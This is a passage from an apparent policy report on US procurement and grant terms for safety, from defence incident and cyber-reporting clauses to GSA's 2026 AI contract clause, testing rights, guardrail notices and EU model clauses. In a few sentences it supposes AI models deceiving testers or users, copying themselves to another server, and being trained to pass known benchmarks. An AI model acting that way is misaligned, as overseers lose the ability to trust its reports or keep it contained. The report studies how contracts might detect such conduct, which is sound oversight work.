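A notice is not an admission of responsibility, so contractors have one less reason to delay it. It also does not release them from liability. The clause gives officials no right to enter a factory. It sets no penalty for failing to give notice, so an agency would have to rely on its general remedies for breach of contract.

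Another defence clause gives contractors a financial reason to report defects early. Under the warranty for technical data, the contractor guarantees for three years after delivery that the data will match the contract, and must report any breach immediately. One version makes the contractor liable for extra damages of up to 10% of the contract price, but not for defects the contractor reports before the government finds them. On a $20 million contract, prompt reporting could save the company up to $2 million.

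### Reporting a cyber incident

The clause on cyber incidents gives the government much more access. Its June 2026 text is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). It applies when an incident affects a contractor's system that holds covered defence information, which is roughly sensitive but unclassified information connected with the contract. It also applies when an incident affects work that the contract designates as critical to moving or supplying the armed forces. The contractor must then:

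1. look for evidence of which computers, accounts and data the incident compromised;
2. report to the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident;
3. send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center;
4. keep images of the affected systems, and relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report;
5. give the department any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis, if the department asks.

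Officials may share what they learn with organisations whose missions the incident may affect, and with people who can help diagnose it. Support contractors who see the material must sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company that reported the incident can sue them if they break the terms.

A subcontractor reports straight to the department and gives the prime contractor only an incident number. This gives the subcontractor less to fear from reporting, because the prime contractor may be a competitor on other work. Under the department's rules, a report is not by itself evidence of inadequate security, and the contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied.

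The cyber-incident clause would avoid the legal puzzle of whether model weights are technical data or software, because its definition of technical information includes both. If a contractor held fine-tuned weights that had a military use and were subject to disclosure controls, it would probably have to report their theft within the clause's 72-hour deadline.

However, officials leave this clause out of contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so it could fail to cover many AI subscriptions. The instructions for the safety-notice clause contain no such exception.

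### Inspecting, testing and ordering safety analyses

Under FAR 52.246-2, the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, the government may inspect and test everything the contract calls for at all practicable places and times, including during manufacture. If inspectors visit the factory, the contractor must give them reasonable facilities and help at no extra charge.

The equivalent clause for commercial products, 52.212-4, is narrower. It lets the agency test items that the seller offers for acceptance but gives it no right to watch the seller make them. An agency that bought a commercial AI model could therefore use the clause to test the finished service, subject to any other terms it had accepted, but not to inspect training.

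The government can charge the contractor for retesting supplies that fail. Under the defence rules, the contracting officer must first consider how often the problem has occurred, what caused it, and whether recovering the money would cost too much.

A defence contracting officer normally needs approval from the head of the engineering office that controls the design before accepting a critical ship or aircraft part that fails a safety requirement. That office can delegate minor cases. The rule stops buyers who are under pressure to meet a delivery date from waiving the requirement on their own. An AI contract could similarly require a technical safety office's approval before an agency accepted a model that had failed a test.

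Defence contracts for buildings that American personnel will occupy during operations abroad must require a safety inspection before anyone moves in. Inspectors check the wiring, fire protection, structural strength and other features against a published building standard. A commander may waive the standard if conditions make compliance impracticable. The system is fairly simple because engineers had agreed on what makes wiring safe long before the contract was written.

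An agency buying complex equipment can order a safety analysis as part of the contract. The military system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lists tasks the agency can choose from, such as keeping a log of hazards or writing a safety assessment report. The contractor has to identify what could go wrong, rate how severe and how likely each hazard is, reduce the risk, and have the right official accept the remaining risk.

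If the contract cites the standard without naming any task, only the standard's general requirements apply. An agency could therefore follow the standard and never receive a safety assessment report, much as agencies have acquired data rights without ordering the data.

The standard already covers software, which it rates by how much control the software has over a hazard, from none to full autonomy, and by how severe the possible harm is. If software can cause a catastrophe before a person can intervene, the developer has to analyse its requirements, design and code, and also test it in depth.

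### Stronger penalties at NASA and the Energy Department

NASA's clause on major breaches describes safety as a material part of the contract, so a serious safety failure can justify ending the contract. The breach must relate directly to the contracted work. The contractor must report it, investigate if the contracting officer requires it, and cooperate with any government investigation.

This penalty may be hard to use. If only one company can build a spacecraft, terminating the contract may hurt NASA more than the company. The clause also applies mostly after an accident, so it does little to reveal hazards beforehand.

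The Energy Department has a wider range of penalties. Private contractors run most of its nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, and the government indemnifies them against public claims for nuclear accidents. In 1988 Congress authorised the department to fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. The maximum fine is $100,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A non-profit contractor's total fines for a year can't exceed its fees for a year under the contract.

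Before operating a facility with significant nuclear hazards, the contractor must write a safety analysis and get the department to approve it. It must then keep its work within the limits of that analysis. If it learns that the analysis may be inadequate, it must make the facility safe, notify the department and evaluate the problem. It must submit that evaluation before lifting any restrictions it has imposed.

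This procedure would suit an AI developer that discovered an unexpected dangerous ability in a model already in use. The developer would restrict the model and tell the agency. Before restoring full service, it would explain why the model was safe. The Energy Department may also cut a fine by up to half if the contractor found and promptly reported the violation itself.

The Energy Department's rules show that a legislature can add public fines to a contract. An agency without a similar statute could not impose such fines on an AI developer.

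### Safety conditions on biological research

Grants can carry safety conditions too. The NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, which date from 1976, require institutions to set up biosafety committees. Each committee reviews experiments and must include at least two people from outside the institution.

The guidelines are unusually broad, covering all recombinant research at any institution that receives any NIH money for such research, including privately funded projects. A university therefore can't avoid the rules by moving a risky experiment to a privately funded laboratory on the same campus. If a university breaks the rules, NIH can suspend funding for the project concerned or for other recombinant work at the institution, or require prior approval of each project.

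Executive Order 14292, which President Trump issued in May 2025, applies harsher terms to life-science awards. It covers "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and that could have significant consequences for society. The order told agencies to suspend federal funding for such work at least until the White House wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days.

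Under the order, each recipient must agree that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. The word comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for public money. Recipients must also certify that they do not take part in or fund certain dangerous research abroad. The government may hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers.

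The order's definition lists seven kinds of result, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Biologists can still disagree about whether a planned experiment is likely to produce one of them. A funding condition for AI would need a similar list, and researchers have had much less time to agree on what it should include.

### Whether companies report and comply

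No public audit appears to have measured how often contractors meet the 72-hour deadline for reporting dangerous parts. The closest evidence concerns counterfeit parts, which defence contractors report to a shared government database. In a 2016 audit, GAO counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits over five fiscal years, more than 90% of them from contractors. Companies therefore do report some counterfeits, but nobody knows how many they missed or found and did not report.

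GAO found that defence agencies disagreed about how much evidence they needed before reporting a part. It recommended a standard process, perhaps with tiers of report for different levels of certainty. Tiers might also help with AI, because a developer often sees worrying behaviour before it knows the cause.

Reports also have to reach people who can use them. A 2022 GAO audit found that the Defense Department had not decided whether to tell everyone who needed to know about incidents that cybersecurity providers detected at defence companies.

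#### Self-assessment and certification in defence cybersecurity

Defence contractors that held covered information had to implement 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. For years, the US Department of Defense largely relied on companies' statements that they had done so. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place.

The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020 to check these claims. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, relied on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have required certification by an approved outside assessor for many contracts from November 2026.

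On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) says that officials considered the costs prohibitive for small businesses and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* cites the department's earlier estimate that outside assessment would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each one between $104,670 and $117,768. At those prices, one round of assessments would cost about $8 billion to $9 billion in total.

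CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that by late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Certificates would generally have lasted three years. Once the programme was fully running, each organisation would have had to complete about 275 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

The department asked companies for comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. That is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

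Much of the cost may come from the security requirements themselves. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reports, says respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation. Companies would have to pay for much of this even without an outside assessor. Many also did not know which information they had to protect.

By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options included clearer guidance and a narrower restart of Phase 2, but Hive Systems notes that the department had not approved them.

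The suspension removed the outside check, but contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, and government assessors can still examine some contractors. The department says that self-assessment also continues, although its July instructions allow buyers to request a self-assessment without requiring them to do so. In February, five months before the suspension, the department deleted an older clause that required bidders to hold a current assessment, leaving the subject to CMMC, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*.

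The companies' own scores may be unreliable. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors themselves question their scores, even as those scores reach a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar gap in two industry surveys. Both surveys came from firms with a commercial interest in compliance work, so their findings call for some caution.

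Phase 2 never took effect, so nobody can compare breaches at certified companies with breaches at companies that assessed themselves. The episode does suggest that an agency needs enough qualified assessors before it makes certification compulsory.

That problem may be smaller for AI, since only a few companies build the leading models. But AI assessors would have to test each major release, whereas a CMMC certificate lasts three years. They would also have no settled list of requirements like CMMC's 110.

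#### False-claims settlements

If an agency relies on a company's word, the False Claims Act deters lying to some extent. Self-assessments can still be very wrong. In 2021, the defence contractor MORSE gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

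MORSE paid $4.6 million in 2025. The same year, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle claims that included the Justice Department's allegation that a score of 98 was false because it described a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. In both cases the government learned of the problem from whistleblowers, who receive part of the settlement.

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* concludes from these settlements that a company can be liable for a false certification even if no breach occurs. That is how the government reads the law, but a settlement does not set binding precedent. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, expect the suspension to increase the legal risk because the government will rely more on companies' own statements.

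The Supreme Court has also made these cases harder to win. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), it held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay, and that labelling a requirement as a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If officials keep paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The wording in the 2025 biology order would therefore help the government in court but not guarantee a win.

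An agency that wanted to use the Act against an AI developer would need a statement that could be clearly false, such as "We ran these 500 tests and the model failed three." If the developer had said only "Our model is safe," the parties could argue about what that meant.

### Legal limits on safety conditions

An agency needs legal authority for any condition it imposes. It can usually buy a safety test as part of the product or service it needs, because Congress has already authorised the purchase. Before adopting a standard clause that would significantly affect many contractors, it normally has to publish the clause for comment, though a class deviation lets it act sooner.

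Courts have developed the rules on grant conditions mainly in cases about federal money for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, because the drinking age affected road safety. The Court said conditions should relate to the federal interest in the programme. A requirement to report failures of a publicly funded AI model would easily meet that test, but one that covered every product the recipient sells would be harder to defend.

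Funding conditions that reach beyond the funded programme can also violate free speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished conditions that define a funded programme from those that use the money to control speech outside it. Requiring incident reports raises less concern than requiring a statement of belief, because the reports are mostly factual. A developer might still object to having to publish opinions about its private models.

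Recipients must also know the terms when they accept the money. The Supreme Court compared federal grants to contracts in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) and held that Congress has to state conditions clearly.

In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts applied a similar idea to grants already awarded. The judge held that the Trump administration could not use a policy change to alter the terms retroactively and then cancel the grants, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. The decision does not bind other courts, but an agency would be taking a risk if it funded an AI project and later used a new safety policy to rewrite the award.

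Ordinary contracts are a little more flexible. In many of them, the government can order changes within the general scope of the work if it adjusts the price. For commercial products, however, the standard terms require both sides to agree to changes in writing.

An agency can provide for later changes in the original terms, but it has to choose which version of a standard applies. DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to follow the version of the security standard in effect when the agency invites bids, unless the contracting officer authorises another. The June 2026 text names Revision 2, although a third revision had been available since 2024. This gives companies certainty but keeps them on an older standard. An AI test could become outdated within months, so a contract might instead let a named body update the test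 questions.

### Which terms would work for AI

The reporting procedures would need few changes to work for AI. An AI contract could require notice within 72 hours of credible information about a safety problem, followed by a written report, and state that the notice is not an admission of fault. The rule that subcontractors report directly would be especially useful, because agencies often buy models through resellers that know little about how the models work.

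A requirement to preserve evidence would also work well for AI. After an incident, the developer would have to keep the exact version of the weights, the system's instructions and settings, and the relevant logs of prompts and responses. Keeping these for ninety days might not be enough if users are slow to notice the harm. Logs can contain private or classified information, so the contract would have to specify who may read them.

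Defining an incident is harder. The defence safety clause depends on contract requirements and physical harm. It could cover a model that gave a mechanic dangerous advice, if the model was part of a covered system, but it might not cover one that deceived its testers or copied itself to another server, because nobody could say whether death, injury or $1 million in damage was likely.

The cyber-incident clause might cover unauthorised copying, because its definition refers to actions taken through computer networks and does not require a human attacker. But the action would have to affect a covered system or covered information. If a criminal used the model to attack somebody else, the developer would not have to report it under this clause.

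AI models also make many small mistakes. Suppose a model answers a million questions a day and gives dangerously wrong advice once in every 100,000 answers. A duty to report each case would produce ten notices a day, and officials would soon stop reading them. A workable clause could require immediate notice of severe or new types of failure and a monthly count of the rest. The parties would have to agree on which failures count as severe or new, because AI developers have no shared definition. Contracts for AI have begun to include notice duties.

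A passing test is at least as difficult to define. In the military system-safety standard's suggested probability levels, "improbable" means less than one occurrence in a million. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* independent trials with no failures, which is about three million trials for a rate of one in a million.

Even that result would apply only to questions like those in the test, and an attacker looks for unusual prompts the testers did not try. The standard's other method, close analysis of the code, helps little with a neural network, because the code that runs it reveals almost nothing about what it has learned.

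An agency can still use the standard's ratings for severity and how much control the software has. A model that drafts letters needs much less testing than one that operates a power station without supervision. The agency could also set a pass mark for a particular use, such as no more than two serious errors in 1,000 maintenance questions. That would be a clear contract requirement, and the agency would have unlimited rights in the results if it commissioned the test properly. Passing the test would not establish that the model was safe for any other use.

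Most of these terms cover only work for the government. The NIH guidelines also cover private projects. A science agency could try the same approach with universities that receive grants for AI research, but a leading AI developer would be more likely than a university to refuse such terms.

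## Rules for buying AI: testing, notice and suspension terms

The US government began writing purchasing terms specifically for AI in 2024, with instructions to its own agencies. In October 2026, GSA, the government's central buyer, adopted a standard clause for companies that sell large language models through its contracts.

### Two White House memoranda

In October 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and operate, published a memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18. For AI that could affect people's rights or safety, it told agencies to require vendors to report serious incidents and malfunctions. It also told them to negotiate enough access to test a system themselves, and to settle in the contract who could use the government's data and any model improved with it.

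The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-22, which dropped the detailed terms on incidents. The new memorandum still required agencies to write regular monitoring and evaluation into their contracts, and it barred vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, which include many military uses of AI.

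The memoranda bind agencies, not their suppliers, so an official still had to turn each instruction into a contract term and get the vendor to agree. That is hard for a team ordering under a contract that someone else negotiated.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 puts the terms into the contracts that other agencies order from. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the contracts GSA had in mind include its supply schedules and its other government-wide contracts. A military office that orders an AI subscription from GSA's catalogue, where the defence data rules do not apply, could therefore get these terms.

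The March draft is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* reports that, after suppliers objected, GSA delayed using the draft and extended the comment period to 3 April. GSA published a revision on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

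After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, effective 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers could use it immediately and may add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow.

| Term | March 2026 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
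| Scope | Contracts for AI, including AI that a contractor uses to do the work | Final: purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Ownership of government data | The government owns what it enters, what the system produces and any custom development | June: protection for the supplier's existing material. Final: outputs exclude third parties' proprietary data |
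| Licence | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's own policies | June: the contract's purpose and commercially available features |
| Testing | Automated tests of the deployed system at any time, with tools from the supplier | Final: right to test kept, but only best efforts to provide the tools |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or performance | Final: same deadline |
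| Incident notice | Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident | Final: within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
| Suspension | Until the supplier deals with performance issues | Final: at any time |
| Liability | Reasonable decommissioning costs if the supplier breaks the "unbiased AI principles" | June: a cap. Final: the cap is 25% of the affected order |
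| Flow-down | The prime contractor answers for every company that provides, runs or licenses the AI | Final: duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft gave the government ownership of any model customised for it, though the developer kept the base model. This departs from the standard data clauses, which give the government only a licence.

But the draft did not require the supplier to deliver the customised weights, so an agency could own a fine-tuned model without ever holding a copy. When the contract ended, the supplier had to delete the weights unless the government directed otherwise in writing.

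According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), an essay for technology buyers, the final clause also requires the deletion of items including "fine-tuned model weights". Deletion protects government secrets, but it could also destroy the best evidence about a failure. An agency investigating an incident should tell the supplier in writing, before the contract ends, to keep the files.

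### What the tests can reach

Under the March text, the government may run automated assessments of the AI system "as deployed and configured for government users". It chooses the benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. It may test for safety, bias, truthfulness or anything else it considers relevant. The final clause, as Will quotes it, gives the government the same right in much the same words.

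The supplier's tools matter because ruling out rare failures takes many thousands of trials, too many to type in by hand. The March draft required the supplier to provide an interface through which the agency's software could send questions to the live system. Zava reports that the final clause instead requires the supplier to make best efforts to provide one. The March draft did not settle who pays for the queries.

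These terms give the government access only to the finished service. Testers can check whether the service, with its filters and instructions in place, will help a user write malicious software. They have no right to obtain the weights, the training data or a version with the safeguards switched off, or to fine-tune the model.

If the service refuses a dangerous request, the testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. The difference would matter if an attacker found a way around the filter. The tests also cover only the government's configuration, and the version on sale to the public may behave differently. An agency that wants to know more has to negotiate for deeper access.

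Still, the clause removes an obstacle agencies face with commercial software, whose standard licence may forbid adversarial testing. The final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a supplier could hardly use such a term to block an automated assessment.

The right may not cover a person who probes the model by hand, as many red-team testers do. The wording better fits a program that generates attacks. An outside laboratory could probably run such a program, because the March licence let authorised contractors as well as government staff use the system.

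The March draft does not expressly allow or forbid the government to publish the results, but the better reading is that it may. The government owns everything the system generates under the contract, and the draft also classes the government's benchmarks and methods as government data. A score calculated by applying those benchmarks and methods to the system's outputs should therefore belong to the government too. The draft mentions giving results to the supplier so that it can fix problems, but does not make that the only permitted use.

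The one restriction is that the government must not disclose confidential documents the supplier provides, unless a specific legal requirement compels it to. An agency could publish the model's answers and its score, but not the supplier's confidential account of why the model failed.

The final clause still treats the model's output as government data, so the same argument should work under it. An agency that plans to publish would still be wise to say so in its order, because a supplier could argue that a detailed account of successful attacks reveals its trade secrets.

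Under the March draft, GSA could test suppliers' AI systems without revealing its questions or methods. A trade group, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give suppliers time to correct failures. The request is reasonable, since a supplier could lose business over a test it has never seen. But a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass the test. GSA could address most of the suppliers' concern by disclosing the subjects and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

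### Notice of weaker safeguards

A supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", makes outputs more biased, or makes the model less truthful or capable. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and any harm it found.

The seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. If a supplier updates its model on 1 March and learns on 20 March that the update made the model more willing to give instructions for building weapons, it has until 27 March to send the notice. By then, agency staff may have used the updated model for almost four weeks.

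The duty to report also applies only when the model changes. If researchers discover a way to bypass the safeguards of an unaltered model, this paragraph does not require the supplier to report it, although the danger to the agency is much the same.

A separate term gives the agency time to test a replacement model. The supplier must use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. This comes closer to a safety check before release. However, Zava points out that many contractors resell a model that another company controls. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

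### Seventy-two hours, but for what?

The March draft required the supplier to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It had to fill in a form for the government's cybersecurity agency, tell the contracting officer, and send daily updates until it resolved the problem. The supplier also had to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

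These duties resemble the defence cyber-incident clause and have the same gap. The draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which covers threats to information and computer systems and breaches of security policy. The duties would therefore apply if a thief copied an agency's fine-tuned model, but not if a model recommended the wrong dose to a doctor at a veterans' hospital.

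*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation. A contractor would have to report training its commercial model on government data, for example. It often would not have to report a failure of the model itself, because the clause only requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate. A contractor that made those efforts has not broken that part of the clause, even if the model gave the wrong dose.

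The 2024 memorandum's phrase "serious incidents and malfunctions" would have suited AI better. An agency can restore something like it by adding to its own order a duty to report specified kinds of harm.

The clause may at least help an agency reconstruct what an AI agent did. The March draft required the system to summarise the steps between a request and its result, including which model handled the request and which sources the system consulted. Zava explains that the summary in the final version covers only steps that the system performs and records. The clause includes a warning that this is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The warning is sensible, because investigators could learn from the summary that an agent opened a file and sent an email, but might not learn why.

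### Suspending use and paying for removal

The March and June drafts let the government stop using a model until the supplier had satisfactorily dealt with performance issues. The final text broadens this power, letting the government suspend use "at any time". An agency that hears of a serious incident at another customer can therefore suspend use without first proving that its own copy of the model has failed.

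The quoted sentence does not deal with payment. An agency that pays by use would stop being charged, but one with a flat annual subscription might keep paying for a model it had switched off, so its order should state what happens to the fee. The power to suspend covers only the government's own use of the model.

The liability term comes instead from a July 2025 executive order, which directed agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", defined as truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order also directed agencies to charge a vendor for decommissioning its model if they terminated the contract for violating those principles. Under the March draft, which followed the order closely, a supplier would have paid reasonable decommissioning costs if its model was found partisan, but would have owed nothing under this term if the model failed a safety test.

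The June revision capped the liability and required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final cap is 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. If an agency cancels a $2 million order for cause and spends $800,000 moving its staff and data to another system, it can recover at most $500,000 under the clause. The cap concerns the cost of removing the model and does not measure the harm the model did while in use.

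These powers give officials broad discretion, which worries people who otherwise welcomed the final text. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", and that the government procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah". But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials still had a little room to coerce vendors, though much less than before.

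The concern matters for safety testing because the same right covers tests for both safety and ideology. A developer that expects a political test may resist giving the government convenient tools for any test. GSA could reduce that suspicion by publishing what it tests for, or by assigning the safety tests to a technical body that does not judge ideology.

### The bar on refusals

One sentence of the March draft would have worked against safeguards. It licensed the government to use the AI system for any lawful purpose and said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over similar terms.

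Many safeguards are required only by developers' own policies, not by law. A company might block requests for help with making a nerve agent, or limit what its model may do without a person's approval. The March draft would have treated such a block as a breach of contract if the requested use was lawful.

The draft did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn therefore expected the draft to mainly affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering. Suppose a developer had trained its model to refuse most questions about making pathogens and added a separate filter to catch what the training missed. The supplier could have kept the trained refusals but would have had to switch off the filter for government users, unless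 a law required the filter.

A government laboratory that studies defences against biological weapons has good reasons to ask questions that a company would normally block, and elected officials may object to a private firm deciding which lawful work the state can do. These are reasons for the bar, but the draft applied it to every agency and every user, and the laboratory could have obtained its own exception. The bar also fit poorly with the duty to report weaker guardrails, because a supplier might have had to remove a filter under one paragraph and then notify the government under another that its safeguards had decreased.

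The ban on refusals seems to have disappeared in June. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the revised licence covered the purpose of the contract and the features that the supplier offers commercially. A supplier's usual filters are part of its commercial product, so an agency that licenses the product also gets the filters. Neither Will's nor Wiley's account of the final clause mentions a ban on refusals, though both would have had good reason to report one.

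GSA had asked in the same document for the power to override safeguards and to test them. It kept the testing power and apparently gave up the override power. An agency can still seek an "any lawful purpose" licence in its own agreement with a developer.

### Who answers for the model

Much of the industry's opposition was about which company should bear the duties. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors cannot guarantee compliance for models they neither own nor run. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to apply only to developers of language models. Nvidia, which releases open-weight models, argued instead that obligations should fall on whoever handles the government's data, not on whoever developed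 the model. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

GSA largely took Nvidia's side. The June draft had assigned duties across the supply chain according to each company's role. In the final version, duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the prime contractor must use best efforts to vet them.

This rule is sensible for protecting data, but it has a drawback for safety. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data, so the clause places no obligations on it. Yet the developer knows most about how the model was trained and which tests the model failed. The integrator may not discover a dangerous flaw, in which case it cannot report the flaw to the government.

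The rules on foreign AI changed in a similar way. The March draft banned AI systems and components from outside the United States. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others complained during the summer that even the revised text might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause relaxes the foreign-control requirements for open-source components and for models whose developers publish the code and training data along with the weights, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights.

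Across the three versions, GSA gave up most on terms that threatened suppliers' property or exposed them to large costs. It kept the tests and the notice of weaker safeguards nearly unchanged, and it broadened the power to suspend. This is expected if companies weigh the cost of complying against the risk of losing secrets, because a test through the ordinary service reveals very little.

This is only weak evidence that developers will accept such terms, though. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, still sees several problems that could keep companies out of the government market. GSA planned to add the clause to its supply schedules on 6 November, so there has been little time for suppliers to leave or for agencies to run a test.

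### Security rules for defence AI

Most defence contracts fall outside GSA's clause. Section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover risks such as model theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insiders who misuse their access. The section defines AI technology to include model weights, which the department's data-rights rules do not mention.

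The act directs the department to build on existing security schemes and gives the CMMC programme as an example. That programme ran short of assessors, and people who understand both computer security and machine learning are probably even scarcer.

The framework is mainly about protecting models from outsiders, so a company could meet every standard and still supply a model that deceives its users. But it might make safety testing easier, because developers would have less reason to fear a leak from an agency or laboratory that met a recognised standard.

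Section 1533 of the same act is closer to safety testing. It requires the department to form a team to develop a common way to assess AI models, including their performance and security. That could give military buyers a shared set of tests to name in their contracts. Developers would still have to agree to the access the tests require, since the section does not give the department new rights in their models.

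### The European model clauses

European public bodies can choose to use model clauses that call for more information from suppliers than GSA's do. The European clauses grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an update in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a lighter version for other systems.

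Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, provide technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also help the public body explain how the system reached a particular decision. The public body can audit the supplier's compliance or have an outside auditor do so.

A European audit and a GSA test would find different problems. Suppose a city buys a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Auditors could examine how the supplier chose its training data and whether it had tested for errors against particular groups. An automated test of the finished service might reveal the errors but not their cause. But GSA's right lets an agency check the live system again after every update, when the documents may already be out of date.

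The European clauses include optional terms on rights to the data sets used with the system, but they leave out intellectual property, payment and liability, which the buyer has to settle elsewhere in the contract. A city that adopted the clauses without further negotiation could therefore have good documentation but no agreed remedy if the supplier broke its promises.

The EU's approach gives public buyers an advantage in bargaining because the AI Act already requires much of what the full version includes. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe has to prepare the documentation for every customer, so promising a copy to one city adds little work.

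American agencies could benefit from that work. GSA's March draft let them request existing documents that showed how a system makes decisions and where it falls short. A technical file written for European regulators would often qualify. Suppliers also had to disclose within 30 days of the award whether they had modified a system to comply with rules other than the US government's, so officials would have known that such a file might exist. The trade secret exception that GSA added in June could let a supplier withhold the most revealing parts of the file.

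## Agreements between the government and AI developers

The US government also negotiates with leading AI developers one at a time. Neither side publishes most of the terms, so the evidence comes from announcements, court records and documents that journalists sued to obtain.

### The 2025 defence prototype agreements

Under the Defense Department's July 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The announcement by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) does not mention data rights, safety tests or incident reports.

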